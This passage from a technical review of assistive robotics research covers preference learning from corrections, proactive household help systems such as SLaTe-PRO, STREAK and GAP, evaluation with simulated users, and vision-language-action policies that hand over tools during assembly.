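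Newman also found that a model trained on a group may not suit a new person. In one experiment, a neural network used people's eye movements and joystick commands to recognise what they were doing as they steered a robot arm. It was right about 70% of the time when the same people appeared in the training and test data. On new people, its accuracy averaged 60% and ranged from 46% to 70%. This supports adapting to individuals, although the network recognised actions, such as looking around before moving the arm, rather than preferences.

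Learning only from behaviour can also go wrong, as Newman acknowledges, because people's immediate choices can conflict with their broader values. For example, a motorcyclist may want to stay safe but not wear a helmet. Someone who has decided to eat less sugar might keep moving the biscuits to the front of the shelf. BLR-HAC would learn to put them there, but if asked in advance, she might say she would rather have them out of reach.

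Two people who share a kitchen could also correct the robot in opposite directions. Newman leaves open how a robot should balance their wishes. With a single table, BLR-HAC would treat each person's correction as a change in one user's preferences, and might move the mug back and forth indefinitely.

### How 199 people set a table

The thesis also includes data from real people who had no assigned goal. In an online study, 199 people each set five virtual dinner tables, choosing from 125 plates, cups and pieces of cutlery and placing them wherever they liked. Some may have had an arrangement in mind from the start and others worked one out as they went.

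Newman then gave AI models examples of a person's arrangements and had them predict another by the same person. The table shows how often the predicted positions were within a fairly strict threshold of the real ones.

| Method | Predictions close to the real arrangement |
|---|---|
| Best AI model | 48% |
| Another person, given the same examples | 43% |
| Copying one of the person's earlier arrangements | 59% |
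| The person restoring her own arrangement | 79% |

In the last row, a program had shifted the objects at random and the person put them back. Even she didn't always return them to nearly the same positions, so small differences may not have mattered to her. The copying method did better than the best AI model, which suggests that people often repeated themselves. But copying also had the advantage of using the objects' exact positions, which the models had to estimate.

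Predicting which objects a person would choose was much harder. One version of the system identified the exact object only 4% of the time without examples and 9% with four examples. But this score, like BALI's mistake counts, treats alternatives as wrong even if the person would have liked them just as much.

These people weren't working with a robot, and the dataset records their arrangements but not how they would have reacted to help. Newman suggests combining the two projects. An AI model that has seen a person's earlier tables would supply BLR-HAC's starting weights, and that person's corrections would then refine them.

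### What real corrections reveal

In BLR-HAC's simulation, the person checks every placement and immediately fixes any mistake. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes learning easier. Real people decide when to step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier finding that people tend to intervene sooner when a robot seems more competent, and sometimes correct it unnecessarily. BLR-HAC would change its weights just as much after an unnecessary correction as after a necessary one, and wouldn't change them at all if a person noticed a mistake but let it pass.

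The timing of a correction can also be informative. If the person stops the robot as soon as it turns towards the top shelf, she probably objects to the destination, whereas if she waits until it is about to let go of the mug, she may only want it a little further left. Wang and colleagues found that early in a correction, timing helped a model predict where the person was heading, but it added little once the correction was over and the model had to work out the precise goal.

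Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, examined 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it moved objects. They turned each correction into two kinds of comparison. In the first, the motion after the person stepped in should have a higher value than the motion it replaced, and in the second, the robot's behaviour should lose value as the intervention approaches. The first kind was particularly useful for identifying the person's goal, and the second for predicting when the person would intervene. Models that combined both did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections they hadn't seen in training.

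The results also bear on BLR-HAC's assumption that preferences are linear, meaning that the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. When Wang and Fitzgerald let features interact in more complicated ways, the error in inferring goals fell from 1.57 to 0.07 on their measure for the best type of comparison. Their features described the robot's motion, such as its direction and progress, so this doesn't show that a table of objects and places would fail. Such a table can give each object a preferred place, but it can't represent a wish to keep mugs beside the plates wherever the plates are, because no weight depends on what else is on the shelf.

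Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used these values to control a robot. Their results show that real corrections contain more information than BLR-HAC's update uses, but they don't show that a robot using the extra information would need fewer corrections.

### Correcting a written memory

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) repeated the preference-change test with an assistant that stores what it learns as short notes in ordinary language. If a simulated user asks for her favourite drink and the assistant has no relevant note, it asks which one she means. If it brings Coke and she replies that she now prefers Sprite, it rewrites the note.

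The study simulated 40 users in household and office tasks. Each user's preferences changed after an initial round of learning and testing, and the assistants then had another round to adapt. The table gives the assistants' success rates in the two tests, during which they received no further help.

| Version of the assistant | Original preferences | New preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
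| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The assistant that could only ask questions ended up performing worse than one with no memory. It was confident in its note about what each user liked, so it did not ask and kept acting on the old preference. Corrections, unlike questions, did not depend on the assistant's confidence. The assistant with no memory also improved, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess, yet the assistant that only asked questions got worse.

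Liang and colleagues prove a related result for an assistant that is always confident about what to do, while preferences change K times over a long series of tasks. Without corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but with them it needs to make no more than about K, one after each change.

The proof assumes that one correction is enough to correct the assistant's memory. In practice, the assistant that used both questions and corrections still failed almost a third of the final tests. The proof also allows questions only when the assistant is uncertain. An assistant that occasionally asked "Do you still prefer Coke?" might notice some changes in preference before making a mistake.

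A written note can cover more than one cell of BLR-HAC's table. If the person says "glasses go on top now", the assistant could apply this to every glass. Notes can also record exceptions. Many of Liang and colleagues' simulated users have preferences that depend on the situation, such as coffee normally but herbal tea when drowsy. A robot that replaced "coffee" with "tea" after one sleepy morning would mistake an exception for a change of preference. BLR-HAC is prone to the same mistake because its table doesn't record the circumstances of a correction.

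### Forgetting old evidence

A robot can also adapt without being corrected, by discarding old observations. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that learns which kinds of task a person prefers to hand over. It compares the physical and mental demands of tasks she does herself with those of tasks she asks it to do. Before each new request, it retrains a small model on only the most recent days of data, so the model can adapt if, for instance, her physical condition changes.

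If the robot keeps only the last seven days of data and the user hurts her back on a Monday, it will have discarded all examples from before the injury by the following Monday. A shorter period would let it adapt sooner but leave it fewer examples to learn from. The robot would also forget preferences that hadn't changed, such as how she likes help with a task she does once a month. BLR-HAC keeps old weights until a correction changes them, so it remembers rare tasks but can also keep an outdated preference until the user corrects it.

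Both approaches suit changes between tasks better than a sudden change during one. The cooking robot in *I've Changed My Mind* handles sudden changes during a task. Its designers tested it on all 870 possible switches among 30 recipes, with a simulated cook who changed recipes once, at a random point. The robot identified the new recipe sooner than an earlier method that relied on only the most recent actions.

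In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change without any correction when the yoghurt went into a glass instead of the blender.

In all these tests of changing preferences, the person or simulated user had a definite preference before and after the change. Someone who hasn't decided where the mugs should go might still find making corrections easier than answering questions, because she can react to a mug on a particular shelf. But she might know only that it looks wrong there, and put it back on the counter. BLR-HAC could then lower the weight of the shelf it chose, but it would have no other place to give more weight.

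It also has no option to leave an object alone. The tidying system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) uses a small model of the person's habits, consults a language model when the small model is uncertain, and can leave an object where it is. This option is meant for people who would prefer that the object not be moved, but it might also suit someone who needs more time to decide.

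## Household help that nobody has asked for

BLR-HAC moves nothing until the person picks up an object, and BALI starts with a request for a meal. A household robot could save more work by putting the oats on the table before anyone asked. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Maithili Patel and Sonia Chernova of the Georgia Institute of Technology describe what such a robot must work out for itself. They also argue that earlier systems seemed to do this well largely because researchers tested them on recordings.

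### What the robot knows beforehand

Patel and Chernova distinguish three levels of assistance by what the robot knows about the user.

| Level | User's goal | User's way of pursuing it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Known | Known | Working on a production line with a fixed order of steps |
| Collaborative | Known | Unknown | Handing parts to a worker who assembles them in their own order |
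| Unprompted | Unknown | Unknown | Putting out breakfast before anyone asks |

They concentrate on unprompted assistance because it is the only level that fully spares people the work of delegating tasks.

The levels describe what the robot doesn't know, not whether the user has chosen a goal. Patel and Chernova's model assumes that the user always acts towards some goal, which depends partly on things the robot can't observe, such as hunger or tiredness. But unprompted assistance also includes preparing for goals that the user will have later. A woman who is asleep at six may not have thought about breakfast, but if she has eaten oatmeal at eight every day for a month, the robot has good reason to predict that she will want it again and put out the oats. But if she stands at the fridge one morning without knowing what she wants, the robot would make the same prediction and put out the oats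 whether or not she felt like eating them.

### Inferring a goal or continuing a routine

Some systems infer what the user is currently trying to do and plan towards it. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built such a helper for simulated homes. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, such as setting the table for three, and a planner predicts what the user would do next under each. If the user does something that wasn't predicted for a goal, the helper discards that goal, and when none are left it draws another 20. It then looks for a step likely to be useful under the remaining goals. If the user has taken two forks but might be heading for either the kitchen table or the coffee table, the helper hands her two plates instead of guessing which table. *ProAct* (2026) applies a similar approach to video, using a graph of each task's steps to choose feasible actions.

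Patel and Chernova point out that these systems need a full list of possible goals, as well as past actions labelled with the correct goals. The systems also help only with a task the user has already begun. A robot that ignores the user's habits can't have her coffee ready at eight, and it doesn't know that she takes cream until she reaches for it.

A recent method removes the need for labels. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained a language model to propose several goals with probabilities and rewarded it when those goals explained what the person did:

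R = Σ qᵢ [log P(a | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a proposed goal, qᵢ is the probability the model gives it, and a is the person's actions so far. The first sum is high when the goals with high qᵢ are plausible and make the actions likely. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities qᵢ, which makes the model less likely to settle on one goal too soon. Since this training rewards goals that explain behaviour, the model would presumably also infer goals for someone who was only looking around.

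Other systems predict the user's next actions from routine, without inferring a goal. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced a system that forecasts where objects will move. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) extended it into a system called SLaTe-PRO. After 60 days of observation, SLaTe-PRO uses the time of day, earlier object movements and activity labels such as "having breakfast" to predict which objects will move in the next half hour. The robot then moves those objects itself.

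Patel and colleagues measured the system's accuracy with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system predicts most of the moves that happen and few that don't. It scored 0.97 for toothpaste, which one simulated user fetched at almost the same time every day. It scored 0.57 overall and 0.43 for activities whose start times varied by more than an hour. Patel and colleagues found nothing in earlier behaviour that would let any model do better than chance at predicting some choices, such as cereal, oatmeal or fruit for breakfast.

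Letting the robot ask one question before each prediction raised the score for those irregular activities to 0.49. The robot asked questions like "Will you have cereal for breakfast today?", and the simulated user always knew the answer.

Action predictors also tend to forget one household's routines as they learn another's. To counter this, *STREAK* (Bartoli, Doğan and Leite, 2024) limits changes to the parts of its network that mattered most for earlier households and retrains on selected old examples. After learning five households in turn, it correctly predicted 25% of the objects that moved, compared with 17% for a network without these measures. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines a small predictor of object use with a language model, which it uses when the prediction is uncertain.

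### Measuring help against a day without the robot

A robot can make many correct predictions and still be a nuisance. Patel and Chernova therefore compare what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it:

help = ΔV − ΔC

ΔV is the change in the total value of the goals that the user completes. ΔC is the change in the total cost of the actions, including the user's effort and any cost of running the robot. Researchers often treat the cost of running the robot as zero.

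Suppose making breakfast normally takes the woman ten moves. The robot puts out the bowl and the oats, which saves two, but it also puts away the milk before she has used it, so she has to fetch it again. She makes the same breakfast in nine moves. ΔV is 0 and ΔC is −1, so the robot's help is worth one move. If the time it saved also let her water a plant she would otherwise have neglected, ΔV would be positive.

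In a simulation, a researcher can run the user's ordinary day without the robot and then repeat the same day with it, which is impossible in a real home.

### Why offline scores are too high

The published tests of SLaTe-PRO and STREAK used offline evaluation, in which researchers compare the robot's choices with a fixed record of what a person did. Suppose the record shows the woman carrying a bowl to the table, but the robot predicts that she will take it to the sink. The test counts one mistake, and the robot makes its next prediction from the record, with the bowl on the table. In a real kitchen, the robot would have put the bowl in the sink, and it might then infer that breakfast was over and put away the milk.

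Patel and Chernova use a simple model to show how such errors can build up. The robot initially makes a mistake at each step with probability ε₀, and every mistake raises that probability by k. After

(1 − ε₀) / k

mistakes, it gets every step wrong. If it starts with a 10% error rate and each mistake adds two percentage points, this takes 45 mistakes. Their proof guarantees with 95% probability that the robot will have reached this point by about step 795. It would probably happen much sooner, because the proof counts mistakes as though they stayed as rare as at the start. But the model also assumes that nothing ever repairs the damage, whereas a person can take the bowl out of the sink. It explains why errors might compound in a kitchen without predicting how quickly they would.

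The recordings also never show the person responding to help. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy user who always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs, but a robot trained to fit the recorded breakfasts would keep preparing for scrambled eggs.

They prove that the best robot that accounts for such changes does at least as well as one optimal for the recorded goals. This follows almost immediately, since the best policy overall can't be worse than any particular policy, and the theorem gives no method for finding the better one. The example is more informative than the theorem, because it shows a goal that the robot couldn't have inferred from any record of her earlier behaviour. The omelette became worth making only after the robot started to help.

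### A simulated user who responds

For a closed-loop evaluation, Patel and Chernova put the robot in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. The users' routines came from HOMER+, a dataset that Patel and colleagues had made for SLaTe-PRO. The dataset covers three simulated households and 24 activities, most of which have variations, such as eating cereal on some days and oatmeal on others. The researchers sampled these routines from scripts that online workers wrote.

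The researchers built two kinds of simulated user. The scripted user follows the day's plan, skips any move the robot has already made, and collects objects from wherever the robot left them. The other uses the language model gpt-4o-mini to respond to unexpected help. Given the day's history and the user's planned moves for the next two hours, the model selects whether to accept the robot's action, undo it, or move the object to where the user needs it. For example, if the robot puts a laptop on the sofa shortly before the user planned to take it to her desk, she may carry it straight to the desk. If the robot puts raw steak in a cupboard, she should return it to the fridge.

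The test counts three effects on the user's work. The robot may save her a planned move, force her to make one differently because an object is in the wrong place, or cause an extra move when she undoes its action. Suppose her ordinary day has 100 moves. If the robot saves 30, disturbs 10 and makes her undo 5 of its actions, the net saving is 25% and the share of disturbed moves is 10%. The F1 score counts saved moves as correct predictions, disturbed moves and undone actions as false alarms, and moves she makes as usual as missed opportunities. Here it would be 0.44.

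Puig and colleagues had already tested a helper interactively, first with a simulated user and then with ten people in the user's place. The amount of time the helper saved did not differ significantly between the two. But each trial covered one task with a fixed goal. Patel and Chernova's simulation runs for weeks, and the robot retrains every five days on data that its own actions have altered.

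### What happened to the action predictors

Both action predictors did much worse when their actions had consequences. The last row shows the results for an oracle, a robot that is given all the user's planned moves and makes each one ten minutes early.

| Method | F1, recording | F1, scripted user | F1, language-model user | Net moves saved, scripted user | Net moves saved, language-model user |
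|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| Oracle | – | 0.651 | 0.617 | 51.3% | 44.4% |

With the language-model user, SLaTe-PRO's two scores together imply that it saved roughly 13 moves in every 100 but made the user undo about 11. STREAK did far more harm. Its net saving was −159.9%, which would mean about 109 extra moves for the user on a day with 68 moves, like one in the paper's example logs. Patel and Chernova had limited STREAK to two actions every ten minutes to keep it from getting completely out of control, so the exact figure partly reflects that limit.

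Some of the fall in F1 seems to come from how the tests count success. A perfect predictor would score 1 on a recording, but even the oracle scores only 0.617 with the language-model user, because people often make several moves in quick succession and the robot can't make all of them first. The original offline scoring also assessed each ten-minute step separately with a half-hour window, so a robot could get credit several times for predicting the same move. The drop from 0.634 to 0.216 therefore exaggerates how much SLaTe-PRO's predictions deteriorated. The share of moves saved doesn't have this problem, and at 2.1% it is still very little help.

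The scripted user never undoes anything, so tests with it understate the damage. STREAK saved a fifth of that user's moves but disturbed almost half of the total. With the language-model user, the same kind of mistake can start a cycle in which the robot moves an object, the user returns it, and the robot moves it again.

To measure how much retraining on data altered by the robots' own actions hurt performance, Patel and Chernova had each robot watch without acting until the last five days. SLaTe-PRO then saved 24.2% of the scripted user's moves, up from 16.6% when it acted throughout, but its F1 score was still only 0.345. STREAK got worse, saving just 0.4%, perhaps because it had adapted to the effects of its own actions when it could train on them. However, Bartoli and colleagues designed STREAK for moving between households, where the robot doesn't cause the change.

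As a possible remedy, Patel and Chernova left the robot's rejected actions out of the retraining data, but net savings with the scripted user fell by 14.3 percentage points. They suggest that the remaining data no longer resembled the home in which the robot had to act, where misplaced objects were common.

### How GAP decides what to fetch

Patel and Chernova's own system, GAP ("grounding, anticipation, and planning"), keeps an explicit list of goals and learns how the user responds to its help. It begins with a log of which objects moved, when and where. A language model divides each day into episodes and names them, for example "wash_dishes". It can later change "cereal_for_breakfast" to "cereal_or_oatmeal_breakfast" if the user eats oatmeal, or merge two names for the same activity. Because the model generates the names, nobody has to supply a list of goals beforehand.

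For each goal, GAP builds a *task graph*, which records the user's moves and how often one follows another. The graph for breakfast might show that she usually takes the bowl to the table first, then fetches the milk or cereal. If the robot has already brought the bowl, it can mark that step as done and continue from there.

During the day, GAP uses a *particle filter* to work out which goals the user is pursuing. The filter keeps 1,000 guesses about her situation, such as "she is making breakfast and has fetched the milk". Each guess can include up to three unfinished goals, so the system can follow someone who does the laundry while the pasta boils. When she moves an object, the filter gives more weight to the guesses that make that move likely.

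The filter also allows for moves that belong to no known goal, but gives them a fixed probability of only 0.001. In the breakfast example, the "not decided yet" hypothesis gave each browsing move a probability of 0.20. At 0.001, GAP would tend to attribute browsing to a familiar goal.

It takes an undone action much more seriously. If the robot puts out a bowl and the user puts it back, every guess that counted this step as done is multiplied by

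ε / (ε + p)

where ε is 0.001 and p is how often the step occurs in the task graph. If p is 0.5, the guess keeps only 0.2% of its weight.

GAP prepares for future goals by training a transformer on the sequence of past goals and their times. The transformer predicts the next goal and when it will begin. These predictions accounted for about a quarter of GAP's actions with the language-model user. They were correct 53% of the time, compared with 62% for help with a current goal.

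Finally, a planner chooses among the moves with a confidence above 0.1. It favours those whose earlier steps are complete, whose time is near and which the user has tended to accept. Initially it acts up to 30 minutes ahead. It extends that limit by about 1.7 minutes after each success with a particular move and shortens it by about 3.3 minutes after each rejection. These changes balance when the user rejects a third of the placements, so GAP will keep acting earlier until she rejects about that many or the limit reaches two hours.

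This target is rather intrusive. Bartoli and colleagues argue that people would rather a robot miss an object than put it in the wrong place, because they have to find anything it misplaces. GAP does stop repeating a placement soon after the user rejects it. Its evidence about what she accepts loses about half its weight in a week, so a single rejection doesn't permanently prevent the robot from offering the same help.

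With the language-model user, GAP had an F1 score of 0.388 and saved 17.7% of moves, about two-fifths of what the oracle saved. It disturbed another 11.7%. With the scripted user, its F1 score was 0.452 and it saved 30.8%. Its results varied much less between households than the action predictors' did.

### Whether the list of goals made the difference

Predicting goals could plausibly help a robot here because a person's goal can stay the same when her actions change. Suppose the robot leaves the cereal bowl on the counter and the woman decides to eat there instead of at the table. Her sequence of moves is now unfamiliar to an action predictor, but GAP can still recognise breakfast and prepare the remaining steps, such as fetching the milk.

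But GAP also learns when to act, tracks what the user accepts and checks whether earlier steps are complete. The action predictors have no comparable way to respond to rejection. Patel and Chernova don't report a version of SLaTe-PRO with these features, or a version of GAP with them but without goals. Testing either would show much more directly whether the explicit goal representation was responsible.

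When gpt-4o-mini acted as the robot and chose what to move next from up to two weeks of past moves, it scored 0.076 with the language-model user and caused even more extra work than STREAK. GAP's success therefore can't be due to the language model alone. However, this version lacked goals and also didn't learn timing or acceptance, so the test can't separate the effects of the goals from those of the other two.

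Some evidence comes from experiments that changed fewer things at once. When Patel and colleagues added activity labels to SLaTe-PRO, its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.57. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of written memory for a robot that assists at a desk. One was a plain list of rules such as "when the person pours cereal, bring milk". The other grouped those rules into phases of the morning, such as preparing food and eating it, so the robot could respond to an empty bowl by bringing cereal before the meal and by putting the bowl away after it.

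The memory with phases improved over five days, whereas the plain list soon stopped improving. The rest of the system was the same, so this is better evidence that a robot benefits from representing something broader than individual actions. But the phases describe where the user is in a routine, not necessarily the end state she wants. Lee and colleagues also tested these predictions offline, on 1,146 labelled video frames of one person.

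Training may matter as much as representation. The Minecraft assistant was trained with a simulated user who responded to its actions, and afterwards it performed just as well without using its goal grid. SLaTe-PRO and STREAK were trained to predict a person's moves and then had to act on those predictions. A policy that learned directly from raw observations, but was trained with someone who could undo its mistakes, might avoid many of their problems without a list of goals.

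### Settled routines and simulated reactions

HOMER+ includes day-to-day variety but no lasting changes in routine. A simulated user may eat cereal one day and oatmeal the next, but the choice is in her plan before the day begins. The language-model user can reconsider where to put a bowl or make a planned move earlier, but it can't adopt a new goal. According to its instructions, the list of moves for the next two hours is complete. GAP therefore has to handle hidden and future goals, but it never has to help a user who is unsure what to do next.

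Lee and colleagues tested a changed routine, in which the user began taking vitamins. On the first day, the robot that remembered the old routine did worse than one with no memory. After updating its memory that night, it performed about as well as a robot that had learned only the new routine. A daily update would come too late for a user who changes her mind during a task, such as making breakfast.

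Their robot also sometimes acted when the user briefly handled an object without going on to the next step. The woman at the fridge might do this when she takes out the yoghurt just to look at it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask in such cases, but concrete options might help her more than a question.

The simulated reactions may not match those of real people either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 language-model users with 451 people on customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). The simulated users were too cooperative and objected less to mistakes than people did. On a scale of resemblance to human users, gpt-4o-mini scored 72, while people compared with one another scored 93. If the model is also too cooperative when it simulates household users, real people would reject more of GAP's help. The finding may not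 apply, however, because handling objects is very different from talking to customer service, and Patel and Chernova gave the model examples of when to undo an action.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate could differ by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that none of four sets of tests for simulated users detected one that favoured a particular agent. GAP and its simulated user both rely on gpt-4o-mini, but favouritism seems unlikely to explain GAP's lead, since the same user rejected most of gpt-4o-mini's actions when that model controlled the robot directly. Testing with a second model would still be useful, and Patel and Chernova agree that studies with real users are necessary.

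Their results also weight every move equally. Carrying a full pot counts the same as picking up a spoon, and someone who enjoys laying the table gains as much from help as someone who hates it. They report disturbed moves separately because they don't know how much extra effort each one causes. On the figures for the language-model user, GAP is worthwhile as long as each disturbed move adds less effort than about 1.5 ordinary moves. For SLaTe-PRO, the limit is about 0.12, so even a short search for a misplaced bowl could cancel the benefit.

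The simulated users' goals stay fixed, so ΔV is approximately zero throughout. The test can detect that the robot saved a simulated user the trouble of making toast, but that user will never use the time saved to make an omelette.

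## Policies trained without a separate estimate of the goal

GAP, BALI and GOOD all keep a list of possible goals and use it to choose actions. A designer can instead train one network to choose the robot's next action directly from its observations. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant came close to this, since after training it acted just as well without its goal grid. Other policies never estimate the goal separately, even in training, and there is a good theoretical argument that they don't need to.

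### Why the history could be enough

A robot calculates its belief from the history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out what follows from this:

Q(h, a) = Q(f(h), a)

Here h is the history, f is the calculation that turns it into a belief, and Q is the reward the robot can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. As in the assistance game, a robot therefore loses nothing by keeping only its belief. The equation also means that a policy given the whole history can do at least as well as one given only the belief, because it could compute the belief internally and act the same way.

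The policy could even do better if the robot's belief is poor. The equation assumes that the belief covers every possibility and uses the right probabilities, which was not true of the robot with three breakfasts on its list. That robot still gave the parfait a probability of 0.92 after the woman had put the yoghurt back. If it acts on this number alone, it can no longer use that fact. A policy that sees the history can use it, and if its training included people who were only browsing, it might learn to offer a suggestion at that point.

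The argument shows that a good policy exists, but not that training will find it. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this with recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. They trained the networks only to predict reward in simulated mazes and mountain hikes where part of the situation was hidden. As training went on, the networks' memories shared more information with the correct belief and lost information about things that didn't affect the reward.

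Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found something similar with partners. Their recurrent agent played Overcooked, a game in which two players make soup, and could decide whether its partner prepared ingredients or served. The partners were programs that differed in how fast they did each job. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed from the agent's internal numbers. The probes could not do this at the start of a game, but they became more accurate as it went on. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered.

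This depended on the training, in which the partner changed in about half of the games, so the agent earned more if it stopped relying on old evidence. The Minecraft assistant had no such incentive because its house never changed. The probes also recovered much less information from an agent that couldn't choose its partner's job and so had less use for that information. The experiment makes it plausible that a policy could learn to follow a user's change of mind, but the partners in it varied in speed rather than in what they wanted.

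Some earlier systems fell between the two designs. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), a robot predicted its partner's strategy as a short list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and its policy used the prediction to influence the partner. That method assumed every partner changed strategy by the same rule. *RILI* (2022) extended it to partners who follow different rules.

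### Copying a helper who already knows

Robots more often learn by imitating people than by trial and error, but imitation can go wrong if the person knows something the robot doesn't. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that a robot may then treat its own guesses as if that person had made them.

Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a helper who knows which of the three breakfasts the woman wants. The helper passes the right item 90% of the time and each of the two wrong items 5% of the time. The robot starts with no idea what she wants. It picks the granola at random and passes it to her, and she pushes it away. She pushes away 80% of wrong items and, by mistake, 20% of right ones. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to her wanting a parfait if it counts only her reaction, and if it also counts its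 own choice of the granola as evidence of what she wants.

| What has happened | Counting her reaction only | Also counting its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing so far | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| She has rejected the granola once | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| She has rejected the granola twice | 0.03 | 0.91 |

A knowledgeable helper would be 18 times as likely to pass granola if the user wanted a parfait as if she wanted either other breakfast. The user is only four times as likely to reject granola if she wants something else. A robot that treats its own choices as a knowledgeable helper's therefore becomes more confident that she wants a parfait each time it passes granola and she refuses. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In their simplest test, a learner had to find the right option out of five. In the settings where latching occurred, it picked one at random and kept repeating it, so it was right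 a fifth of the time even after 2,000 rounds of feedback.

Language models can make the same mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives the example of a model that writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own sentence as evidence that they are. Javdani and colleagues avoided the problem by having their robot arm ignore its own motion when it updated its belief. A designer can't add that rule directly to a policy that has no separate belief, so the policy has to learn it.

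In *on-policy* imitation, the learner acts for itself and training corrects it in the situations its own actions lead to. Swamy and colleagues prove that such methods eventually match the expert on average, provided that the history reveals the fact hidden from the learner, such as the user's goal, and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. Their proof also assumes that this fact stays the same throughout the task, so it would cover a user with a fixed but unstated goal, but not one who changes their mind partway through.

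### A robot that learns when to hand over a screwdriver

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs to help people assemble things without being told what to do next. The robot might fetch a screwdriver when someone starts on the back of a chair, then pass it to her when she holds out her hand.

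The policy receives images from two cameras, the position of the arm and gripper, and an instruction that stays the same throughout the task. Xu and colleagues describe what it has to learn as

π(a | o, l) = ∫ π(a | o, l, z) p(z | o, l) dz

where o is the observation, l is the instruction, a is the robot's movement and z is the help the person wants at that moment. A robot with an explicit estimate would calculate p(z | o, l) first and then choose a movement. The VLA learns only the left-hand side, so there is no separate estimate to inspect.

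The main model, π0.5, receives only the current observation, not the whole history, and Xu and colleagues assume that this is enough to reveal what the person wants. In their tasks it was, because an outstretched hand or a newly placed block was visible. It would not be enough in a kitchen if the only sign that someone had changed their mind was that they had put the yoghurt back a minute earlier.

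To train the policy, one person sat at the table and assembled the object while another operated the robot by remote control. Xu and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations per task and trained a separate model for each:

- In *Abstract Assembly*, the person places coloured blocks and the robot adds a block of the same colour. If hers is purple, it can choose either red or blue.
- In *Mini-Chair*, she can attach the seat or the back first, and the robot has to bring the matching bolts and screwdriver.
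- *Radio* is a longer assembly with ten handovers and two other steps for the robot.

With new partners, π0.5 completed all ten trials of both Abstract Assembly and Mini-Chair. A model without π0.5's general training on robot tasks completed half of the Mini-Chair trials, because it succeeded with only one of the two possible orders. Its demonstrations had covered both equally. Learning to respond to people took more data than learning to handle objects. On the Radio task, π0.5 made no errors in handling objects after 20 demonstrations but needed up to 60 to learn handovers reliably.

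### False starts

The robot sometimes began to hand over an object before the person was ready, which Xu and colleagues call a *false start*. They attribute this to the policy predicting a *chunk* of 16 movements at a time, which covers 1.6 seconds of a demonstration. If the person in a demonstration holds out her hand one second after an image of her still working, the movements paired with that image include the start of the handover. The policy therefore learns to move sometimes when the image shows a person still working.

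The robot can reduce the problem by carrying out only the first few movements of each chunk and then looking again, but this makes its motion less smooth. Xu and colleagues instead made it more inclined to wait. They found the places where the robot had usually waited in the demonstrations. When the arm is near one of these, the system generates 16 possible chunks and favours those that would keep it there:

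π′(a) ∝ π(a) exp(λ r(a))

Here r(a) is higher for chunks that end near the waiting place, and λ sets how strongly the system favours them. The system also shifts the chosen movement slightly towards the waiting place. Farther from that place, the correction switches off and the policy acts as usual.

In one test, the robot held an object for five minutes while its partner sat still. When it carried out all 16 movements of each chunk, it completed an average of 2.8 unwanted handovers. With the correction, it completed none, and its drift fell from about 2 metres to 7 centimetres. On the Radio task, the correction slowed its average response to a real request from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

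The correction is a general bias towards waiting, based on where the arm is, and contains no information about what the person wants. It helps someone who isn't ready, including someone who hasn't decided, but it can't distinguish people who are undecided from those who are unready for other reasons. Xu and colleagues also noticed more false starts when people moved around, so the problem might be worse with a person who picks things up while she decides.

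Sixteen participants then assembled the radio with each of two versions of the robot. One carried out four movements at a time without the correction, and the other carried out 12 at a time with it. Every participant finished the assembly with both versions. The corrected version was significantly faster and had fewer failures that required a reset, but it made more mistakes that it could recover from. It also bumped people's hands more often, an average of 0.5 times per session compared with 0.06. Eleven participants preferred the corrected version.

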